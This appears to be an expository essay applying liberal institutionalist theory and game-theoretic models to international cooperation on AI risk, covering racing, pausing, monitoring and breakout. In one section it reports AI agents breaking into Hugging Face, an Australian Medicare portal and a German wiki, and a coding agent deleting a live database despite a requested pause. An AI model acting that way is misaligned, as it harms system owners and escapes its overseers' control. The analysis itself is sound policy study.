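# Liberal institutionalism and international cooperation on AI risks: rules, information sharing and joint verification

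## What liberal institutionalism says, and which AI risks cross borders

Liberal institutionalism is a theory of international relations. Its central claim is that self-interested states can make and keep agreements without a world government when institutions give them information, clear rules and a way to catch cheating. The American political scientist Robert Keohane did the most to develop it. In the early 1980s, he wanted to explain how rich countries could keep cooperating on trade, money and oil as the United States, which had built most of the arrangements for this cooperation, became less dominant. The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some harms from AI can start in one country and affect others, and no authority can order every country to prevent these transnational AI risks.

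Scholars call the absence of such an authority anarchy. They mean that a state with a grievance has no police to call and no court whose judgment anyone is sure to enforce, not that there is disorder. An institution, which much of the literature calls a regime, is a lasting set of rules, norms and procedures that states accept in some field. Not all institutions have an organization to run them.

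Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's pursuit of its own interest happens to serve the others' too, so no state has to change its policies. States cooperate when their policies conflict and each adjusts to the others. A theory of cooperation is therefore needed only where states don't already get along.

### Why states would want institutions

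Two states may fail to make an agreement that would benefit both because they lack the legal backing that firms have. A firm that orders steel for next year signs a contract and can sue if the steel never comes. Keohane argues that states want institutions for much the same reason that firms want contracts and courts.

The argument starts from what economists call market failure, where trades that would leave both sides better off do not happen. The standard example is the used car. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers less than a good car is worth, so the owner of a good car declines. Both wanted the sale, and neither is stupid or malicious, but the seller has no convincing way to show the buyer that the car is good.

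Keohane adds a result from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor drying. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, which leaves each $5,000 better off without a regulator stepping in. Coase's result depends on three conditions: clear rules about who is liable for what, perfect information, and bargaining that costs nothing. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, used these conditions to argue for institutions. World politics meets none of them, so good bargains will often fail, and an institution that repairs even one of these defects is worth having.

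Suppose two governments would each prefer that both test powerful AI models before release. Neither can see whether the other's companies ran the tests, nobody has settled who pays when a model does damage abroad, and every round of talks begins with an argument over what counts as a test. Any of these problems can prevent an agreement that both governments want.

Institutions offer states modest help in cooperating. Keohane compares regimes to contracts and warns against treating them as weak governments. States bend, break and renegotiate the rules, but the rules still give everyone a standard for judging a partner's record. They also link issues, so cheating on one puts cooperation on others at risk. Keohane makes another point that matters for a technology as secretive as AI, which is that a government that hides its decision-making will struggle to convince partners that it means what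 it promises. They will discount its promises, much as a buyer offers less for a used car whose condition he can't check.

Keohane also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, since a working regime produces the information that keeps it working. This is more encouraging for existing institutions than for AI, where states would have to build most of the institutions from scratch.

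Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, list five things that institutions can do. Each has a plain counterpart in AI.

- They provide information. On July 1, 2026 a scientific panel of the United Nations (UN), with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as one of its co-chairs, released a preliminary assessment of AI. As Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes it, the aim was to give member states a shared base of evidence.
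- They lower transaction costs, the expense of negotiating and checking. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. With a definition on paper, governments need not argue after every incident about whether it counts.
- They make commitments more credible. A promise to test models is worth more if outsiders can check that the tests took place, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and Western contributors, recommends coordinated checks of this sort.
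- They establish focal points, meaning one prominent option among several that would do. The Strategic Foresight Group has proposed that countries report AI incidents within 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. A deadline of 48 or 96 hours might serve as well. The trouble in such cases is not cheating but settling on a number, and a published proposal gives states something to settle on.
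- They support reciprocity, the exchange of like for like. Imagine a country that warns others about software flaws its AI systems have found. It will want to know who returns the favor, and a common record of warnings would show it.

### What the theory leaves open, and the realist reply

Keohane and Martin say explicitly that institutionalists do not expect cooperation where leaders see no benefit in it. One therefore cannot derive an AI agreement between the United States and China from the theory alone. Missing information and missing rules become a plausible explanation for the lack of an agreement only after one has shown that both countries would gain from it.

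The theory is also not an argument for world government, and it does not imply that peace is assured or that cooperation will be good. Keohane points out that some regimes, including cartels and alliances, exist to disadvantage outsiders. Two leading AI powers that agreed to preserve their lead over everyone else would be cooperating successfully in Keohane's sense.

Liberal internationalism is a foreign-policy doctrine, often associated with the US president Woodrow Wilson, whose supporters want states to build international institutions, open their markets and promote liberal democracy. Liberal institutionalism, by contrast, explains how states cooperate. It doesn't require them to share values or be democracies, so it can apply to the leading AI powers, which are not all democracies.

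Realists also start from anarchy, but they are more pessimistic about cooperation. In their view, power and fear drive what states do, and institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. John Mearsheimer, the realist whom Keohane and Martin were answering, wrote that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". Realists argue that a state cannot know its rivals' intentions, so it must plan for the worst, and that it must also worry about a partner gaining more from a deal than it does. When an institution seems to have kept the peace, realists explain the peace by the balance of power behind it, as Mearsheimer did with NATO, the Western military alliance.

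Keohane and Martin have two main answers. The first is that states spend heavily on institutions, which would be odd if institutions did nothing. This is only suggestive, since governments also spend money on appearances, as they partly concede. Their second and better answer is that states plan for the worst because they lack information. Realists have always valued spying, so to be consistent they should also value an institution that can supply some of that information.

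Liberal institutionalists also have some evidence that institutions can have effects of their own. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied rules against oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on how the rules were written. New rules about the kinds of tanks ships could use sharply changed how much oil crews dumped on purpose. But findings about oil tankers may not apply to strategic weapons, and Keohane and Martin admit that it is hard to separate an institution's effects from those of the interests behind it.

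Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, made a realist case about AI, arguing that the United States had no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose. It also argued that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If both points hold, better information will not help much, because the shared interest that liberal institutionalism requires is missing or too weak.

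### Two games

Much of this disagreement is about what the two sides want, and two simple games illustrate the difference. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves five years. Whatever the other does, each suspect serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve a year, although they would have served only thirty days if both had stayed silent.

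Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint in AI development and racing ahead. The payoffs are Keohane's, with A's listed first and higher numbers better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, differs only in that each state's best outcome is mutual restraint, with racing alone second.

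| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This small change in payoffs allows information about B to affect A's choice. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 2 + 2*p* from racing and 1 + 2*p* from restraint. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so reassurance about B's intentions doesn't change A's best choice. In the trust dilemma, A can expect 2 + *p* from racing and 1 + 3*p* from restraint, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. Evidence that B is holding back can therefore be enough by itself to make restraint A's best choice.

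The two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma can escape it only if something changes the payoffs. Keohane imagines that they belong to the Mafia, so that one who confesses can expect to be murdered on release. Silence then becomes the best choice for both, even though they are as self-interested as before. States face no comparable enforcer, but they deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate, which may have a similar effect.

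Which game describes AI depends on what leaders believe would happen to the winner of the race. The prisoner's dilemma fits if they think the first country to build a far more capable system will gain a safe and decisive lead. If they think a hasty winner might lose control of its own system, racing alone is much less attractive, and the trust dilemma fits better. Bengio told the Security Council that everyone loses this race. If that includes the winner, leaders who came to believe it would face the trust dilemma, in which cooperation is easier.

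### How harm from AI travels between countries

General surveys sort AI risks by cause or by effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, divides them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks that come from widespread use. For cooperation between states, it matters more how harm that begins in one country reaches another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such harm is built into AI supply chains and worldwide deployment. Four kinds of risk are relevant here, and they cross borders in different ways.

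The most familiar cross-border risk is deliberate misuse of AI for a cyberattack or biological attack. The World Internet Conference report describes how AI makes it easier to write malicious code and to find dangerous knowledge. The attacker, the model and the victim can be in three different countries. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer's government can no longer switch the model off. The harm then spreads over computer networks or, if the weapon is a pathogen, through infected travelers.

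Loss of control can cross borders without an attacker, because an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can act against its instructions and reach machines abroad through the internet. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. In June, another OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The company took months to disclose this, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki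 site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had published the story. These incidents fell far short of catastrophe, but they show that agents can reach systems abroad and that the affected country may be the last to find out.

Accidents can cross borders when countries depend on shared infrastructure. If banks, power grids and public services in many countries rely on the same model or cloud provider, one fault can reach all of them. The World Internet Conference report warns of such cascading failures once operators build AI into critical systems. Its example of an agent damaging a working system is small: in July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked for a pause in changes. Predicting cross-border failures from cases like this is an extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one.

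Military misjudgment can cause harm across borders when an AI system wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to attack and commanders respond as if the report were true. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that military uses of AI are important but does not cover them. This omission matters because the report is one of the few recent assessments with both Chinese and Western contributors, and military misjudgment is the risk that most directly concerns their armed forces.

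### A faster race and a misread incident

Each of these risks is worse between rivals, because rivalry can escalate. With AI, there are two kinds of escalation to worry about.

One risk that crosses borders is a faster AI race. A government hears that its rival is ahead and tells its companies to spend less time on testing. The rival notices and does the same. No single decision looks reckless, but after a few rounds both are releasing systems that neither would have released without a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments should not respond to a rival this way, because competition between great powers has been most stable under transparent rules. Realists would dispute this history and attribute the stability to the balance of power.

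The other is a misread incident. Australia and the United States are allies, and the Medicare breach produced anger but no military alarm. If the same agent had got into a Chinese ministry, or a Chinese agent into an American power company, the victim would have seen an intrusion from a rival's territory and had to decide whether a government ordered it. The rival would have truthfully denied it. Keohane recalls that the strategist Thomas Schelling faced this problem in 1960 when he asked how the United States could prove to a suspicious Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling's answer was that "it is not going to be enough just to tell the truth". The accused state needs a way to authenticate the facts, which means letting outsiders look. For a rogue agent, those facts would include the company's records of what it had told the agent to do, and the victim would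 need them before it chose a response, not three months afterwards.

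## Whether one state can contain the risks alone

An international institution would have little to do if each country could protect itself from AI by regulating its own companies well. Supporters of cooperation argue that it cannot, from three premises:

1. Harm from AI spills over borders, so a state that counts only its own losses will do too little to prevent it.
2. A state's rules do not bind foreign developers, and no rule can call back model weights that a developer has already published.
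3. A state that slows down alone has to fear that a rival will overtake it.

Their conclusion that no state can manage the risks unilaterally goes further than the premises allow. A state that does too little, reaches only some developers and is put at a disadvantage by its caution might still remove much of the danger.

### Harm that falls on other countries

An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to firms that deploy AI agents without checking their work. Such a firm keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk. A government can correct this at home by taxing or regulating the firm, but nobody can tax or regulate a government whose neglect harms people abroad.

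As an illustration with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion, and state A would bear 30% of that cost. A can spend on safety in steps of $10 billion, each less effective than the one before.

| Safety spending by A | Chance of disaster | Expected saving, world | Expected saving, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | falls from 10% to 5% | $50 billion | $15 billion |
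| Second $10 billion | falls from 5% to 3% | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Third $10 billion | falls from 3% to 2.5% | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |

A takes the first step but not the second, because the second would cost it $10 billion and save it only $6 billion. The chance of disaster therefore stays at 5% instead of falling to 3%, even though the second step would be worth $20 billion to the world as a whole.

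As in Coase's laundry example, the two sides could strike a bargain. The second step would leave A $4 billion worse off and save other countries $14 billion, so both sides would gain if those countries paid A $7 billion. But the other countries would have to agree on the odds, divide the cost among themselves and check that A had spent the money on safety.

Within a country, victims can also sue, which gives companies a reason to be careful, but this works badly across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply, even though the case was simple, with one victim and one developer.

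The spillover premise gets weaker as the disaster gets bigger, a limit its supporters rarely mention. If the disaster in the example cost $10 trillion, A's own share would justify all three steps. A government that thought AI might kill its whole population would have enough reason to pay for safety without considering harm to foreigners. Spillover better explains why states neglect moderate harms, such as an agent breaking into another country's health portal.

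### Developers that domestic rules do not reach

A government can require its companies to test a model before they publish the weights, but after that its rules affect only the copies in its own country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local authorities can pursue the local firm, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible.

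The rules of a large market can have some effect beyond its borders. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow the European Union's AI Act, and may find it easier to apply the same rules everywhere. But this gives the EU no leverage over a military laboratory, or over a developer that gives away its model weights and doesn't care about European sales.

Domestic rules can also slow foreign developers indirectly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that restraint in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (use to train their own models) and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress, and it would shrink as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

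No state can contain the risks alone, but a country that hosts leading developers can do more to contain them than this suggests. Most countries host none and can do much less.

### The fear of being overtaken

Employees of the leading AI companies described this fear themselves in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warn that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how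 fast the most capable models improve.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that their request implies everyone would have to slow down together, and each would need a way to verify that the others were doing so.

The letter is good evidence that people who build these systems see an international side to the problem, but weaker evidence that they are right about it. Although they know the pressure inside their companies firsthand, they have no special knowledge of what the Chinese government would do. It is also convenient for a company to believe that it cannot slow down alone.

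In one small case, competition seems to have shortened a company's restraint but not prevented it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, and links the difference to commercial pressure. Yet Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for others, and Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

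### A model of racing and pausing

Whether a state would do better to race whatever its rival does is a question that one can put into a model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, did this for a moratorium on superintelligence, by which they mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant kinds of thinking. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Four variables determine the rest:

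- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how loosely a head start translates into victory.

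Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner always avoids catastrophe if it paused, but only with probability s = 0.85 if it raced. They base the 15% risk on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, so it is a rough figure.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. Let Q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause too when

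C ≥ W × Q × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better to pause anyway when

C ≥ s × W × Q × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

These thresholds produce four possible worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The formulas give the following ranges of C for four cases.

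| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

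Contrary to a common claim, racing is therefore always rational only in the Preemption column. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to both companies and countries, but for equal rivals in the first row, the race is a trust dilemma at any value of C between 1.6 and 8.9.

Whether states race also depends on how much better they think winning is than losing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, which amounts to W = 1. If they believed that the loser would keep even 30% of the value of winning, the range in which both states race would halve.

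In the model, a clear leader can remove more than half of the risk by pausing alone, but an equal rival can remove less than a fifth. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race. It falls to just under 6% if the 88% favorite pauses, but only to about 12% if one of two equal rivals pauses, because the racing state will probably win. It falls to zero only if both pause.

A "pause" in the model only handicaps a state, which can still win, and the assumption that its win would carry no risk is generous. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out repeated moves, additional countries and domestic politics. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

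The model has a further problem that they do not discuss. The same number, s, determines both how much speed a state gains by cutting corners and how much danger it runs. The model therefore cannot represent a government that thinks racing is fast and almost safe, which may well be what governments in a race believe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of C are rising, and cite polls, open letters, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they imply. But as AI progresses and superintelligence looks more achievable, σ falls. This moves states from the second row of the table to the first, where they must fear catastrophe more before they will pause.

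### What a state can do without its rival's consent

Some strategists would rather rely on a lead than on an agreement. The leader would use part of its head start to work on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This approach doesn't need the rival's consent, but the rival must fail to catch up, and the leader has to know roughly how far behind the rival is. If the leader overestimates its head start, it will set aside more time for safety than it has.

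The strategy also makes an eventual agreement harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The United States would make this threat alone, but it would do so to obtain China's consent. Within the United States, Karpf (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei, whose company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

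Export controls on AI chips are the main means of keeping a lead in AI. Anthropic credits them with defending democracies' advantage in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The controls do not require the target's consent, but they do require the cooperation of other countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. They can slow a rival but cannot make it careful, and they may deepen its distrust.

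In the moratorium model, a mutual pause between equal rivals becomes possible once C reaches 1.6. When one state has a clear lead, the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because it has little chance of winning if it pauses. Above 3.6, the leader and follower are both certain to pause, while equal rivals would still need to trust each other.

A harsher option is deterrence by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that bids for dominance through superintelligence should expect its rivals to stop it, and that this expectation deters states from trying. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.

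Deterrence by threat of sabotage should appeal to realists, since it relies on power and fear and requires no treaty. A state can build the means of sabotage on its own. But deterrence works only if the rival knows which projects would provoke an attack and the state making the threat can detect those projects in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to make the steps of escalation clear to each other.

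Without such an understanding, the policy could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A government whose data center failed for ordinary reasons might suspect an attack, and one that saw a large new data center might attack a harmless project. Even successful sabotage only delays a program and doesn't make the next attempt safer.

Domestic pacing is the most promising unilateral option because it acts directly on the systems a government can regulate. In the September essay, Amodei divided the work by who has to agree. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, common speed limits need coordination among companies in democracies and some government support, and a global limit also needs the agreement of authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing,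 embedded evaluators with employee-like access, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some object that China would exploit even a slowdown. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

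AI Futures Project's proposals are more drastic. One would let companies use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Another would require them to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% to make models more capable. The group thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing now, with little preparation.

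It also gives purely illustrative figures for how much this might achieve. Development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over, and domestic regulation cuts this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If these figures are roughly right, acting alone is well worth doing but far from sufficient. The group would tighten the American limit if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. To do that, the US government would have to know what Chinese developers were doing, so even this domestic policy depends on information from abroad.

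### Which risks one state can reduce

A state acting alone can reduce the risks that begin under its own jurisdiction and limit the damage from some that begin elsewhere. It can make its developers test their models, contain their agents and secure their weights. It can stop its banks and hospitals from all depending on one provider, and it can keep its commanders from acting on unchecked AI warnings. None of this needs a treaty, and a country with a clear lead can do more of it at less risk.

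One state cannot make a foreign developer keep control of its systems, and it can only defend against the misuse of model weights published abroad. It cannot end a race by itself unless its lead is so large that it has little competition. It also cannot settle a misread incident alone, because the country that is suspicious needs facts held in another country. Australia could have secured its Medicare portal better without help, but it depended on a company in the United States to stop the agent at its source and report the breach promptly.

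## When a monitored agreement makes restraint worthwhile

Even if two rivals would both rather hold back than race, each still needs a reason not to break their agreement secretly. Liberal institutionalists think monitoring, which means collecting evidence on whether each side complies, can provide that reason. It only has to make each side expect to do worse by racing secretly than by holding back.

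### What reciprocity needs

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and Keohane set out conditions for cooperation between rivals in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They emphasize the payoffs, the number of players and the "shadow of the future", meaning how much weight states give to later dealings with each other. They had arms as well as trade in mind, and Keohane and Martin later quoted their aim of showing that "a single framework can throw light on both".

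Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that, even in a prisoner's dilemma, states are more likely to cooperate when they would gain little by exploiting the other side and lose little by being exploited. Cooperation is also more likely when mutual restraint would bring large benefits, when mutual racing would do great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

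Future dealings matter because they make reciprocity possible. In Keohane's prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 points a round for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 4 for racing alone. Suppose B will race forever once it notices A racing, and A values each round at a fraction *f* of the round before. If B notices after one round, A gains one point by cheating and then loses one point in every later round, so restraint is A's better choice when *f* is above 0.5. If B takes four rounds to notice, A gains the extra point four times before the losses begin, and *f* must be above about 0.84.

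Slow information can therefore undo an agreement even between states that care a lot about the future. Wrong information is just as harmful, since a state that retaliates against an innocent partner invites retaliation in return. Axelrod and Keohane argue that reciprocity works only if states can identify a defector, aim their retaliation at it and have enough reason to carry it out. An institution can help them identify the defector, but the states still have to retaliate themselves.

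An agreement is harder to enforce when more states join it. If ten states sign and one cheats, each of the others may leave the punishment to someone else. With AI, it is also hard to retaliate against the cheater alone, because a state that responds by racing to develop AI endangers the eight that complied. An agreement between the two leading AI powers would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would leave everyone else out.

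Roussel and colleagues cite a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes an AI disaster more likely, because teams that know the race is close skimp on safety. This is a problem for institutionalists, who usually expect more information to help. Reciprocity depends on knowing whether rivals are complying, and an agreement should ideally provide that information without also revealing who is about to win.

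### How tempting it would be to cheat

The amount of monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much each side wants to cheat. Catalini and colleagues think the temptation is overwhelming. They score a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows capability, so in their model a state that does more than the minimum loses ground, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But their score leaves out catastrophe. A state that maximized it would race even if it were certain to lose control of the system it built, so we cannot use the model to judge whether fear of that outcome would change the game.

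*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet each side does best by sabotaging the other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They begin with what advocates of racing themselves assume, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, each side has strong reasons to fear the race, including a race it wins:

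- A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent may attack the project before it is finished.
- A system that can defeat the world's armies is also an existential threat to its owner if the owner loses control of it.
- Whoever controls the system at home could overpower the rest of the government, so the United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (The published table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back. In Keohane's version of the trust dilemma, the threshold was one-half. The worse the race is compared with mutual restraint, the less reassurance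 a state needs, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

They also describe a case in which a state would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, building it is safer. Evidence that lowered their estimate of the chance that China will build it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if American values and the technology stayed the same.

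The argument works well against someone who accepts both the military advantage and the dangers, but a government can easily believe in the advantage and not the dangers. Katzke and Futerman also say that rational states would hardly need enforcement, since neither would have a reason to cheat. That is true only if both governments are convinced that winning is dangerous and each knows that the other is convinced.

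In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how to tell the two games apart. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 10, getting it second is worth 2, and two equally careful states have equal chances of being first. If one state hurries, its chance rises from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 1.6. But hurrying also harms both states through accidents, misuse or conflict. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that shared harm is below 1.6, and a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is above 1.6.

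The game then repeats, but unlike in the usual theory, it ends when AGI arrives, leaving no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Suppose the shared cost is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that careful and hasty development are equally profitable until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can then sustain restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. A round lasts as long as the other state takes to notice and respond, so slower detection raises that chance. The chance also rises as AGI gets closer, which weakens the threat of retaliation, and states need faster monitoring to compensate.

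### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that states considering a pause in frontier AI face the harder game, the prisoner's dilemma, and works out whether they would pay for enough monitoring to escape it. Gan's example is Plan A, a scenario by AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

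The danger in such a pause is a breakout, a secret advance meant to gain a lead that the other side cannot answer in time. To estimate how much time the other side has, Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries to the follower. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

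In a simple version with constant research speed, a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months,

where *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stops, *a* is what the follower gains each month by its own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower gains 3.4 points a month on its own, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap. While the leader keeps moving, the follower advances 16.7 points a month, so it is six months behind. When the leader stops, the contribution from diffusion shrinks month by month, and the follower needs 12 months to cover the 100 points.

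Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. Diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress in this model, and the follower again needs 12 months to catch up. Nobody has measured these quantities. Gan chose them to match the AI Futures Project's judgments about how far behind a follower would be and how long it would take to catch up.

A leader could thus pause alone for about a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both states race at full speed, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and 27% if both do. But a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7%.

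These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower instead finishes its own AI with its weaker safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with the 24-month joint pause. So a pause achieves little in this model unless something also makes the follower's later development safe.

In the same simulations, acting alone can raise the global risk. A rule like AI Futures Project's, under which companies use only older models for AI research, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68% but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. This happens because the rule slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when both have very dangerous systems. A fixed division of compute, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers the global risk to 41%.

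### What deterrence costs

Gan's agreement game has four possible payoffs for each state. *C* now stands for cooperation, not for the cost of catastrophe as in the moratorium model.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| *C*: both pause | 2.5 |
| *T*: a state breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| *R*: both race | 1.0 |
| *S*: a state stays paused while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

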